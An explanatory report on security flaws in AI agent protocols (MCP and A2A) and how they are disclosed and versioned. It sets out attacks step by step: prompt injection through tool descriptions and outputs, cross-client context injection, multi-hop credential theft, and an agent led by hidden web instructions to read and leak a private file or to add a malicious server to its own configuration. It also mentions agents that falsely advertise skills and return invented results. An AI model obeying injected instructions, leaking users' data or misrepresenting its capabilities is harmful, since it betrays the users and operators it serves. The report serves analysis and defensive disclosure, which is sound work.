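# Vulnerability disclosure and versioning for AI agent protocol specifications

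## How agent protocols and vulnerability disclosure work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and other software carries them out. An agent protocol is a set of rules for how AI agents exchange messages with tools, users or other agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another.

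Each protocol has a specification, a public document that defines the messages and what the software at each end must do. Many independent teams write programs to match it. If the specification contains a security weakness, thousands of programs can follow it perfectly and still be open to attack. In vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it and, later, the public. Versioning means publishing changed rules under a new label so that two programs can establish which rules they are both using. Both practices are much older than agent protocols.

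### Why agent protocols exist

Before MCP, developers usually wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic, 2024) gives this duplicated work as the reason for a new standard. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes it as the N×M problem, because connecting N models to M tools takes N×M connectors. With a shared protocol, each model and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of N+M. For 10 models and 50 tools, that means 60 adapters instead of 500 connectors.

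The saving comes from everyone relying on the same design, which is also how one design mistake can reach everyone.

### The Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the specification, divides an MCP system into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It manages the connection to the language model, asks the user for consent and enforces security policy. One or more clients run inside the host, and each communicates with exactly one server. A server gives access to, for example, a folder of files or a company database. It can offer tools (functions the model may call), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates).

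MCP's designers wanted servers to be very easy to build, so they gave the difficult work to the host. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation history and controls what passes between servers. Much of MCP's security therefore depends on how well the host's developer implements these controls.

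Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format in which a request names a method and a response carries a result or an error. MCP has two standard ways to move these messages. In the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a local process and the two exchange lines of text through standard input and output (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026). In the Streamable HTTP transport, the server is an independent process that can handle many clients, and the client sends messages to it as ordinary web requests to a single address (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

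The transport affects who can repair a server. A company that runs a remote server can update it once for all its users, while a stdio server is installed separately on each machine and each copy needs its own update. Stdio also requires the client to run a program on the user's computer before any protocol messages are exchanged, which a remote connection does not.

### One tool call, step by step

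The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a server that reports the weather. A user asks an assistant about the weather in New York, and the following happens:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of its tools. One entry has the name `get_weather`, a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which shows that the tool needs one piece of text called `location`.
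2. The host places the tool's name, description and schema in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces output. The model selects `get_weather` and fills in "New York" as the location. The host may ask the user to approve the call.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument.
4. The server looks up the weather and returns a short text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
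5. The client passes this text to the model, which uses it to answer the user.

The server supplies the description in step 1 and the result in step 4, and the model reads both. A malicious server operator can put instructions in either text in the hope that the model will follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. The model writes the argument in step 3, so a server that inserts it unchecked into a database query or a system command may run whatever an attacker has caused the model to write.

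MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs. Clients should show users the inputs before a call so that users can notice private data before it is sent. Since the 28 July 2026 revision, every request also includes the protocol revision and the client's capabilities, because servers may no longer rely on information from earlier requests. The client and server may add their own names and version numbers, but the protocol does not verify these, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns developers against using them for security decisions.

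### Agent2Agent

An MCP server performs a defined function on request, whereas A2A connects an agent to another agent that makes its own plans, often on behalf of another company. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), gives the example of a planning agent that delegates a driving route to a vendor's agent with which it has had no previous contact.

The planning agent first fetches the vendor's agent card, a file at a fixed web address that identifies the agent and describes what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. It then authenticates and sends a message with the request. The vendor's agent may answer at once or create a task, which has an identifier and a state. The planning agent can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or register an address where the vendor's agent will post them. The task may pause while the vendor's agent waits for more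 input or a fresh login. It ends when its state becomes completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The vendor's agent returns any output, such as the route, as an artifact.

The planning agent sees only the card, the task's state and the output, not the other agent's model, memory, tools or reasoning. The designers chose this opacity so that companies could cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that it also prevents the client from checking what happens to the data it sends. The vendor writes its own card, and signing it is optional. Authentication covers one hop at a time, so if the vendor's agent passes the work to a third agent, that agent can identify the vendor but has no assured way to identify the original requester.

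The two protocols often appear together. An agent may receive a task over A2A and call several MCP servers to complete it.

### From the specification to the running service

People often use "MCP" to mean the specification, its official libraries or the products that use it. Distinguishing between them helps in security work because different people control each one.

| Layer | Examples | Who can change it |
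|---|---|---|
| Specification | MCP 2026-07-28, A2A 1.0 | The protocol's maintainers |
| Official SDK | MCP's TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries | The maintainers of that SDK, within the protocol project |
| Independent implementation | Cloudflare's Agents SDK, mcp-use | The company or volunteers who publish it |
| Deployed service | The MCP servers of Figma and Supabase | The organisation that runs it |

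A software development kit (SDK) here means a library that implements the protocol so that other developers do not have to. In practice the layers form chains, such as one that appears in the comments accompanying the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July. The company Manufact publishes mcp-use, an open-source framework built on the official SDK, and hosts thousands of MCP servers. A correction to the specification would have to be made in the SDK, then in mcp-use, and then on the servers of Manufact's customers. A developer who implemented the specification directly would receive nothing through that chain and would have to read the new text and change the code by hand.

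The people who write the specification also cannot compel anyone to make the change. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, a comparison of agent protocols with internet protocols, note that third parties can still deviate from the approved text. They stay close to it because they want their software to work with everyone else's. Some deviation is also legitimate. All MCP implementations must support the base message format, the versioning rules and the basic message patterns, but developers may leave out other components, including tools. A weakness in an optional feature affects only the software that includes it.

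The layers give rise to two kinds of weakness. A specification flaw is present even when every party follows the specification correctly. An implementation flaw is a fault in one piece of software that a correct implementation would not have. If the MCP specification didn't require servers to validate tool inputs, that would be a specification flaw. If it does require this and a weather server doesn't validate its inputs, the server has an implementation flaw, which its developer can fix without consulting anyone.

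A few capitalised keywords in a specification determine whether software counts as correct. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) use the same keywords, defining MUST as mandatory, SHOULD as recommended and MAY as discretionary. Internet standards authors have used these words in roughly this way since 1997, when RFC 2119 defined them. Under RFC 2119, a developer may disregard a SHOULD for a good reason after weighing the consequences.

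Under MCP, there SHOULD always be a human able to refuse a tool call, but a developer who builds an unattended overnight agent may have a defensible reason to omit this and still conform to the specification. Lotfi and colleagues criticise A2A because many of its critical security controls are only SHOULD or MAY. Raising a SHOULD to a MUST is harder than it looks, because software that omitted the control no longer conforms and somebody has to rewrite it.

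Adoption figures give some idea of how much software this could involve, though each counts something different. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that MCP's official SDKs were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with about 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads since launch have passed 5 billion. These numbers overstate the count of developers, since automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, and they exclude implementations that use no official SDK. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026. Tool calls from ChatGPT users have grown even faster than downloads, reaching 98 times their January level in August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

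The evidence for A2A is weaker. Ghumare counted more than 150 supporting organisations in August 2026, but an organisation can support a protocol without running it.

### Who decides what the specification contains

MCP began as an Anthropic project and now has a formal hierarchy. According to the Model Context Protocol governance page, maintainers look after areas such as an SDK or the documentation. Six core maintainers steer the specification and meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Above them are two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, and Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic engineer whose new role Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April. Either can veto any decision. Lead maintainers appoint and remove core maintainers, and hold their positions for life.

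Changes to the specification go through Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. The announcement that introduced them, Model Context Protocol (2025), compared them to the proposal systems of the programming languages Python and Rust and invited anyone to submit one. A maintainer sponsors the proposal. The core maintainers vote on it and must also approve any breaking change, meaning one that stops existing software from working.

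Maintainers must record their decisions and the supporting discussion publicly. This works much better for new features than for unfixed vulnerabilities, because an SEP that explained how to exploit the current revision would reach attackers and developers at the same time. Under the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, which defines the project's roles, vulnerability reports therefore go to a private advisory first.

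In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. A2A had moved to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it joined the AAIF on 17 August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 member organisations on 22 October, but most have little formal power. The eight "platinum" members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals to add projects. The "gold" members share one more seat. The same eight companies fill the technical committee, which oversees best practices and the foundation's technical vision.

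The donation left MCP's hierarchy in place, so the lead and core maintainers still decide what the specification contains. A2A has its own Technical Steering Committee, which replied when Lotfi and colleagues reported their two most serious findings to the A2A maintainers. The researchers and the committee are now working on changes to the A2A specification.

Bucknall and colleagues see a problem of accountability here. All of MCP's core and lead maintainers work for the eight platinum companies, and the wider community cannot remove them. By contrast, the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main internet standards body, fills many of its senior posts through a committee of randomly selected participants, and participants can petition to have a leader removed. Bucknall and colleagues think MCP's leaders could decline to adopt a security measure that did not suit their employers. They do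 not allege that this has happened, and they concede that a small group might push security improvements through faster than a large one. Having so few decision-makers is convenient for someone reporting a flaw, since eight people can agree to change the specification, but they cannot control the software others have already built from it.

### How ordinary disclosure works

Most disclosure practice developed around a simpler situation. Suppose a company sells photo-gallery software that customers run on their own web servers. A researcher discovers that the download page accepts file paths outside the photo folder, which lets any visitor read private files on the server.

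In coordinated disclosure, fixes are ready before the details of a flaw become public. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company's security address, with the steps needed to reproduce it. Publishing it immediately would help attackers while customers had no defence. The two sides agree on an embargo, commonly 90 days, during which those who know about the flaw keep it secret. This protects customers while the company works on a fix, and the deadline discourages the company from neglecting the report.

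The next step is triage, in which the company's engineers reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability, identify the affected versions and judge its severity. Many organisations rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts the answers to a set of standard questions into a score from 0 to 10. The questions include whether the flaw can be exploited over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly an attack would damage the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under CVSS version 3.1, the gallery flaw scores 7.5, or "high", if it lets any visitor read all the server's files but not alter them. If the visitor needed an ordinary account first, the score would drop to 6.5, or "medium". This base score describes the flaw in general and does not measure how much a particular customer stands to lose.

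During the embargo, the engineers write and test a patch. They also obtain a CVE ID, a public identifier for this one vulnerability under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. The ID helps people recognise the same flaw in news reports, security scans and a customer's IT records. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue these identifiers, each within an agreed scope. Many software companies are CNAs for their own products, and other CNAs include open-source foundations, national response teams and research groups. If the gallery company is a CNA, it assigns the identifier itself. Otherwise, the researcher or the company asks a CNA whose scope covers the case.

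On the agreed date, the company releases the patched version with a security advisory, a notice that gives the CVE ID, the affected versions and what customers should do. The CNA publishes a matching CVE record. Scanners use the record to alert customers who still run an old version.

Open-source projects often do all of this on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its Security Advisories feature lets a researcher report a flaw privately to the maintainers, who can discuss the report and prepare a fix in a private copy of the code. They can then request a CVE ID from GitHub, which is a CNA, and publish the advisory.

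The CVE programme does not require this sequence. According to its rules, participants work under a variety of disclosure policies, and the rules list only common elements, such as contacting the supplier, an embargo and a coordinated publication date.

### One vendor, one codebase

In the gallery case, the same company receives the report, keeps it confidential, writes the patch and tells customers which version to install. Some customers will be slow to install it, but they all need the same version. The CVE rules reflect a similar assumption. They define a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", and a product normally has a supplier that can change it.

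A specification flaw in MCP has no such supplier. The researcher can report it to the maintainers, but the people who need to prepare fixes include SDK authors, framework developers, host applications and server operators, many of whom the maintainers could not name. Telling them all would probably end the embargo. The patch is a change to a document, which users cannot install. The advisory cannot list one safe version number, because an SDK, a framework built on it and a server written from scratch will each have their own fixed version, released on different dates, and some may never have one. The maintainers can correct the specification and the official SDKs, but not the tens of thousands of servers that other people operate.

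## Finding out whether the specification is at fault

A researcher who successfully attacks an agent has evidence about one running service. The cause could be that service's settings, the framework or SDK it uses, or the specification they follow. If the specification is at fault and the researcher tells only the service's operator, every other implementation stays exposed. Reporting a fault in the service to the protocol's maintainers doesn't help either, because they can't fix it.

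### The full-compliance test

One way to find out is to ask whether the attack would still work if every party obeyed the specification and turned on every optional safeguard. If it would, the specification is at fault. Lotfi and colleagues used this test in their analysis of A2A 1.0. They count a party as fully compliant if it satisfies every MUST and SHOULD and enables the safeguards marked MAY, such as signing agent cards. They assume that the software has no ordinary programming errors and that connections are properly encrypted. The attacker must also comply, logging in with a valid account and sending only messages that the protocol allows.

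Under this test, an attack that an optional protection would stop doesn't show that the protocol lacks a defence. For example, authorisation is optional in the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a researcher finds an MCP server that gives files to anyone who connects, that server is dangerous, but the attack fails once the operator turns authorisation on. The maintainers might still decide that such an important control should be mandatory, but they would then be strengthening the wording of an existing rule.

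Lotfi and colleagues also give the test a formal version. They define a protocol vulnerability as a triple, V = (π, ρ, φ):

- π is a feasible attack trace, meaning a sequence of protocol steps that fully compliant parties could carry out.
- ρ is the security property that the trace violates. It has to be a goal that the specification states.
- φ is the missing primitive, the protocol element (such as a field or a check) whose absence permits the violation.

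A candidate fails if any rule in the specification, however weakly worded, would prevent the trace. The condition on ρ stops analysts from faulting a protocol for failing to do something its designers never intended, and the maintainers can start a repair from φ.

### Entering another client's conversation

The most serious A2A findings include one that Lotfi and colleagues call cross-client context injection. A2A groups the messages and tasks of one conversation under an identifier, the `contextId`. Suppose that a supplier's agent serves many customers. Client A is a manufacturer negotiating an order, and Client B is a rival with its own account. The attack would go as follows:

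1. Client A logs in and sends a message saying that it can spend up to $40,000. The message has no `contextId`.
2. The supplier's agent creates a task and a context, X, and returns both identifiers. Section 3.4.1 of the A2A specification lets the agent use X to keep the conversation's history and the text that its language model will read.
3. Client A sends more messages with X, and the agent adds them to the history.
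4. Client B logs in to its own account and sends a message with `contextId` X and no `taskId`, asking for a summary of what the parties have agreed so far. Section 3.4.3 allows a client to start a new task in an existing context in this way.
5. Section 3.4.3 also requires the agent to reject a message whose `contextId` and `taskId` do not match. Client B supplied no `taskId`, so there is no mismatch. The agent creates a new task for Client B inside context X.
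6. The agent's model reads the history of X and writes the summary, which includes Client A's spending limit. The agent sends it to Client B.
7. Client B's message remains in the history. When Client A returns, the model reads both clients' messages as one conversation. If Client B has written that the delivery address has changed, the model may act on it.

Section 13.1 of A2A requires servers to check authorisation on every operation and specifically covers listing, reading and cancelling tasks, so Client B could not have opened Client A's task directly. Lotfi and colleagues read these requirements as applying only to tasks, which leaves contexts without an owner.

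Their reading is open to dispute, because section 13.1 begins by applying its limits to "tasks and other resources". If a context is a resource, an agent that admits Client B is breaking a MUST and is at fault. But the same section lets each agent define its own authorisation boundaries, so a developer who protected tasks and ignored contexts could still claim to comply. The wording is at least unclear on a point that affects customers' private data.

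Client B also needs to know X. Identifiers can leak through logs, and section 3.4.1 does not require agents to make them hard to guess. Some developers have reasons to put meaningful information in them. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon that builds each context identifier from the names of the application, the user and the session, so that the receiving agent can work out who is asking. Eon runs both agents, which limits the risk, but such an identifier is probably easier for an outsider to guess than a random one.

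Lotfi and colleagues propose fixing the flaw by requiring the server to bind each context to the authenticated client that created it. If anyone else used the identifier without the owner's permission, the server would have to reject the message with the authorisation error in section 3.3.2, without reading the context's history. Section 3.4.1 would state this check explicitly, and owners could still choose to share a context. The researchers tested the proposal in Alloy, a language for checking designs by computer. Alloy found the attack when the model included only A2A's existing protections, but the security property held once they added context ownership.

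The wording would need care, because Section 3.3.2 also forbids servers from revealing that a resource exists to a client with no right to it. If an agent accepted unknown context identifiers but returned an error for Client A's, Client B could tell which of its guesses were correct.

### How A2ABreak searches a specification

Lotfi and colleagues found this flaw with A2ABreak, a system that uses language models to turn the specification's prose into a finite-state machine. A finite-state machine describes the states an interaction can be in, such as "waiting for a fresh login," and the events, called transitions, that move it from one state to another, such as receiving the login.

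A2ABreak makes one pass through the specification for definitions and another for sentences with keywords such as MUST and SHOULD. It then merges the results and checks each statement against the original text. For A2A, this left 929 statements, of which only 283 described states or transitions. Most of the others concerned message structure, such as which fields a message must contain. After removing duplicates, the system produced a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. People reviewed the work between stages.

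The system then looks for weak points in the map, such as a sensitive transition with no authorisation check. For each candidate, it retraces the attack step by step, assuming full compliance with the specification, and looks for a rule that would stop it. It also searches the whole specification in case the element that seems to be missing is in another section.

Five discovery runs produced 17 different candidates, and the automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, rejected four because existing rules prevented them, and found one duplicate. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were correct, a precision of 73.3%. Without this review, about one in four reports sent to maintainers would have been wrong. Reviewing a finding took about 15 minutes or less, so the output is still a useful source of leads.

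The 11 flaws vary in seriousness. One lets an interrupted task wait forever because A2A sets no time limit. Another lets an agent advertise skills it does not have, receive confidential data and return invented results. Signing the agent card doesn't prevent this, because a signature proves who published the card, not whether its claims are true.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with the share of real flaws found, so with a precision of 73.3%, the score implies that the system missed nothing. But the researchers had no independent list of A2A's flaws, so they could not count any that all five runs missed, and there probably are some. When they tried the map-building stages on 14 established protocols with known state machines, A2ABreak recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. It could miss an attack that depends on a transition it did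 not recover.

For comparison, Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the state machine and asked it to find attacks. Two runs produced nine candidates, all of which failed the same verification, mostly because Claude had overlooked a rule that already prohibited the attack. They conclude that an explicit formal model is essential. Their result supports using one, but two runs of a single language model can't show that every language model would need it.

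One complete pass of A2ABreak cost $40.97 in model fees, including $34.67 for building the state machine. The 11 flaws came from five discovery runs, so finding them all would have cost more, perhaps $54 to $66 at the same prices. By comparison, earlier researchers spent about 2,800 hours annotating mobile network specifications by hand. At this price, a protocol's maintainers could afford to check every draft before publishing it, but attackers could also afford to check the published version.

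### Two flaws that one patch could fix

Two well-known MCP vulnerabilities of 2025 were implementation flaws, although both let an attacker run commands on a user's computer.

The first, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, an open-source program that lets an application designed for local MCP servers connect to remote ones. When a remote server requires a login, it supplies the address of the login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed the address to the operating system without proper checks. A malicious server could hide a command in the address, and on Windows, PowerShell would run it. Version 0.1.16 fixed the problem.

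MCP did not require mcp-remote to handle the address in this way. The full-compliance test assumes correct software, which would never treat a web address as a command, so the attack is ruled out. Without that assumption, almost any programming error could count as a specification flaw, because no specification lists every mistake a developer might make. The patch changed no MCP messages, and clients that already opened addresses safely did not need it.

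CVE-2025-49596 affected MCP Inspector, the MCP project's tool for testing servers. Inspector has a web page that the developer opens in a browser and a separate proxy process that can start a local server over stdio. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it requests, so a malicious website that the developer visited could make it start any program the attacker chose. Version 0.14.1 added a secret token for each session and checks on where requests came from.

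Inspector did not require a login on the connection between two of its parts. Other MCP software does not use that connection, so only Inspector's users had to update. The MCP project supplied Inspector, but the fault was in that product rather than in the protocol. Whether the stdio transport itself gives clients too much power to start programs is a separate dispute.

### Breaking a rule and lacking one

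Official code can also break the specification it is supposed to implement. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases, and for missing rules, in five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol. Their system, AgentThread, extracts the clauses of each specification, records whom each one binds and how strongly, and translates them into TLA+, a language for describing how a system can change. A model checker then searches a small model of the protocol, limited to 12 operations, for a sequence that breaks a security property. Where they could, the researchers replayed that sequence against a real SDK.

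The researchers applied 11 checks to each of five protocols, for 55 combinations. Ten passed, another ten did not apply or fell outside the study, and the other 35 are the paper's specification-level findings. No protocol passed every check. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings, but that number is uncertain because a separate summary in the paper lists 20 combinations as failing in both the specification and the implementation, and the paper does not explain the difference.

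A gap in a specification does not always leave users exposed. In one MCP case, the specification-level model failed a check on session handling, but the HTTP transport made up for the gap in the tested software.

Zheng and colleagues classify each failure by the relevant text in the specification. They call it non-conformance if the software breaks a MUST, a recommendation gap if the specification only recommends the control, and a design gap if the specification has no such requirement and the analysts think it needs one.

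The MCP specification that the researchers studied requires servers to sanitise tool outputs. They sent five texts containing injected instructions through the official SDK, which passed them all on unchanged. They count this as non-conformance. Three official reference servers also passed on every injected text in the tests, so those servers have an implementation flaw even if the rule binds only the server's developer and not the library.

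In A2A, by contrast, the model checker found a sequence in which one agent passes on more authority than it received. A2A has no rule that limits delegation, so this is a design gap. An MCP example falls between the two. A credential can remain valid after its session closes, even with no attacker involved, and MCP only recommends limits on how long credentials last.

Some of the 35 findings are therefore not specification flaws by the full-compliance test, because they would disappear if everyone followed the recommendations. Zheng and colleagues also took the security properties from their own framework, and acknowledge that these may not match every protocol's design goals. Lotfi and colleagues, by contrast, would accept only a goal stated in the specification. Their attacker can send only permitted messages, while AgentThread's can forge claims about an agent's capabilities.

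AgentThread also tested protocols in combination, because some attacks use only servers that work as intended. Zheng and colleagues describe a case from security researchers at Snyk Labs in which a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. One MCP server fetches the page, which contains hidden instructions. The model follows them, reading a private file through a second server and sending the contents to the attacker through the first.

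The researchers modelled eight pairings, including MCP with A2A and one MCP server with another, and checked 43 security properties that should hold across the connection, of which 30 failed. For example, when MCP tool output fed into an A2A system, injected instructions could lead an agent to use more authority than it had received. These figures come from small models built to look for such failures, so they do not measure how often the attacks succeed in real deployments.

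It is hard to decide who should repair such a flaw. MCP gives the host control over what passes between servers, but Zheng and colleagues found no rule against text from the web causing the agent to read a private file. Improving either server would not add that rule. The host's developer could enforce it, and the specification could require hosts to do so.

### When the maintainers meant to leave it out

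Maintainers can answer any report of a missing rule by saying that they left it out on purpose. A2A's maintainers had already faced a version of the context flaw in March 2026, when a developer using the name amit-raut proposed a security patch to the protocol's Python SDK. The patch would have added an option to make the SDK remember which caller first used a context and reject anyone else.

A reviewer replied that A2A does not require contexts to belong to a single user and that "the authorization model for a context is entirely up to the agent developer". Another project member added that the SDK stores nothing under the context identifier. It passes the identifier and information about the authenticated caller to the developer's own code, which can make the check. amit-raut accepted that the protocol leaves authorisation to developers and offered to keep the new check optional.

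The project's position is reasonable because several people may want to share a conversation, and a strict ownership rule would get in their way unless A2A also gave them a way to share. But the second project member also reported fixing a few bad patterns in A2A's own sample code. If the project's samples handled contexts badly, other developers have probably made the same mistake.

Other parts of the A2A project leave similar work to developers. A2A's *Security Guide* for the .NET SDK makes the application's developer responsible for authentication, authorisation and keeping different customers' data apart. It warns that failing to meet these responsibilities will lead to vulnerabilities.

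A2ABreak anticipates the objection. Under its rules, a vague statement that implementers will handle something does not count as a deliberate exclusion. Without this rule, maintainers could explain away almost any gap, but applying it requires analysts to judge what is vague. Section 13.1 states plainly that the protocol does not prescribe authorisation boundaries.

A later draft of the specification is even more explicit about a related case, in which an agent pauses a task to ask for permission. The draft says that A2A does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, and that the implementation, the credential issuer or an A2A extension must do so. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity systems for agents, calls this boundary deliberate. A statement like this in a specification makes it harder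 to call the missing rules an oversight, but adding it does not stop an attack that already worked.

A more useful test is therefore whether each party can protect itself without the others' help. This is possible for context injection, because the supplier's agent can identify the caller and keep Client B out of Client A's conversation while still complying with A2A. A clearer specification would help many developers, but they can all add this protection without waiting for one.

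The answer is different for another of A2ABreak's findings, multi-hop identity loss. Suppose a user gives a task to Agent A, which passes it to a malicious Agent B, which passes part of it to Agent C. Agent C needs a credential, so it pauses and asks for one. The request travels back along the chain and appears to the user to come from Agent A. The user obtains the credential and sends it down the chain, where Agent B can keep a copy and reuse it.

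Neither the user nor Agent C can solve this alone, because no A2A message identifies the original user or the agent that asked for the credential. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the whole chain and credentials that only the intended agent can use. They would accept either a change to the core protocol or a standard extension, as long as everyone in the chain enforces it. Eon puts the user's name in the context identifier, which solves part of the problem, but Schifter notes that this works because Eon owns both ends. Two companies that had never agreed on a format could not rely on it. Calling the omission a design choice is much less convincing here, because developers working separately cannot make up for it.

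### Signs that point to each layer

The signs below are a starting point for an investigation. They can mislead because two products with different names may use the same SDK, and two unrelated teams may make the same mistake.

| Layer | Evidence for a fault here | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The attack works when everyone obeys every rule and uses every safeguard | An existing MUST already forbids a necessary step |
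| Official SDK | Programs built on the SDK fail, while programs written without it do not | The SDK gives the developer's code the information needed to make the check |
| Independent implementation | A patch to one product stops the attack without changing any protocol messages | Products that share no code fail in the same way |
| Deployed service | The same software is safe elsewhere with different settings | A new installation fails with every safeguard on |
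| Host or other software joining several servers or protocols | The attack needs two or more components that are each safe alone | One component is enough for the attack |

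## Deciding whether intended behaviour is a vulnerability

Maintainers sometimes respond to an accurate security report by saying that the protocol is meant to work that way. One such disagreement, over MCP's stdio transport, became public in April 2026. The security company OX Security called the transport's design a critical vulnerability, while Anthropic called the same behaviour expected. They agreed on what the software does but disagreed about whom an application may trust to configure it and who should protect users when that trust fails.

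### How configuration becomes a command

To start a local MCP server, a client reads the name of a program and its arguments, such as Python and the path to a script, from its configuration. *How Anthropic's MCP stdio model turns configuration into code execution*, by the security firm Cantina, traces these values through the code of the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. Each SDK passes the program to the operating system, which runs it with the client's privileges. The client can find out whether the program is an MCP server only by trying to talk to it. If it is something else, the client reports an error, but the program has already run.

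Anyone who can write the configuration can therefore run commands on that machine. A developer editing a file on their own laptop gains nothing from this, because they could already run any program. It matters when somebody else can influence the file. Cantina lists three elements of an attack: software that accepts a command from configuration, a path by which untrusted input can reach that configuration, and a client that runs the result with meaningful privileges. The stdio transport accepts commands from configuration by design, and the application built around it largely determines whether the other two elements are present.

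### OX Security's case

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's researchers began by examining a single product, GPT Researcher. This research assistant let users define their own MCP server, and any command they entered in the definition ran on the machine hosting the assistant. The researchers first suspected an adapter from LangChain, a popular agent framework, but then found that the adapter was passing the command to MCP's own SDK.

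OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* bases its argument on this inheritance. The official SDKs start the configured command without checking it, so the frameworks built on them, and the products built on those frameworks, do the same. Many of the products let outsiders influence the configuration through a web page, a file that an AI agent can edit, or a public registry where people look for servers to install. The researchers told the trade press that "developers are not security engineers", and OX argues that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to discover the problem, whereas one change to the SDKs would protect everything downstream.

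OX ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers. On LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM, an attacker did not need to log in. In the AI code editor Windsurf, the agent could add a server to the configuration, and the editor started it without asking for approval. OX calls this attack "zero-click", although the user first had to copy a prompt from the attacker's website. The project led to more than 30 disclosures and at least ten CVE IDs for individual products.

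The headline numbers need more careful interpretation. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a security tool for agents, breaks down the download figure, and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* explains how OX estimated the number of vulnerable systems.

| Reported figure | Basis | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million downloads | Roughly the sum of 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP | The other two projects depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice |
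| About 7,000 public servers | 7,374 results from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines | A server with stdio active may not let outsiders change its configuration |
| 200,000 vulnerable instances | An extrapolation from the public servers | OX did not observe these systems |
| 9 of 11 registries | OX submitted a harmless test server to each | Acceptance shows weak review, not that users installed anything |

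OX also sells products that detect this pattern, and it announced new checks for it alongside the research. Others have confirmed the most important parts. Cantina's reading of the code supports OX's account of the mechanism. In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Hirschberg (2026) attacks OX's framing but accepts that the research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs. Hirschberg is chief technology officer at ARMO, another security vendor, and had little reason to favour OX.

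The US National Security Agency (NSA), which has no product to sell, published guidance in May. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) does not discuss the OX dispute, but it calls MCP's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It recommends both better coding and clearer specifications. None of these three sources tested the figure of 200,000, which is best treated as a guess about scale.

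### The case for leaving the design alone

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, a month after Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic called launching the command "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design a secure default. In a second reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic rejected the report because the user can approve or deny a change to the file. This seems to address the attacks on code editors, since relying on user approval makes little sense for a web page open to strangers. Both quotations reached the public through OX. VentureBeat found only one word from Anthropic on the record, "expected".

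The technical case for treating this as intended behaviour does not depend on Anthropic's wording. MCP trusts configuration by design, so anyone who can write the file is treated as allowed to run programs on that machine. If an attacker can write it, they have already crossed a boundary elsewhere, and the fix belongs there. Stdio is also designed to start local processes. Restricting which programs it may start would either break servers in use today or shift the attack to a permitted program.

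Hirschberg points out that developers have worked with this arrangement for years. Since about 2015, Jupyter, the notebook software used by data scientists, has started programs named in a JSON file. Package managers run installation scripts named in a project's files. Git, the version control system, runs any script in its hooks folder, and nobody calls that a vulnerability. Git's vulnerability in 2024 was that a malicious repository could write into the hooks folder while a user was copying the repository.

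On this view, host applications must control who writes the configuration, and MCP requires this for one-click setup of a local server. The client must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval before going ahead. Cantina notes that Cursor, another AI code editor, stopped its agent from writing to MCP-sensitive files without approval after a report that injected instructions could make the agent add a malicious server.

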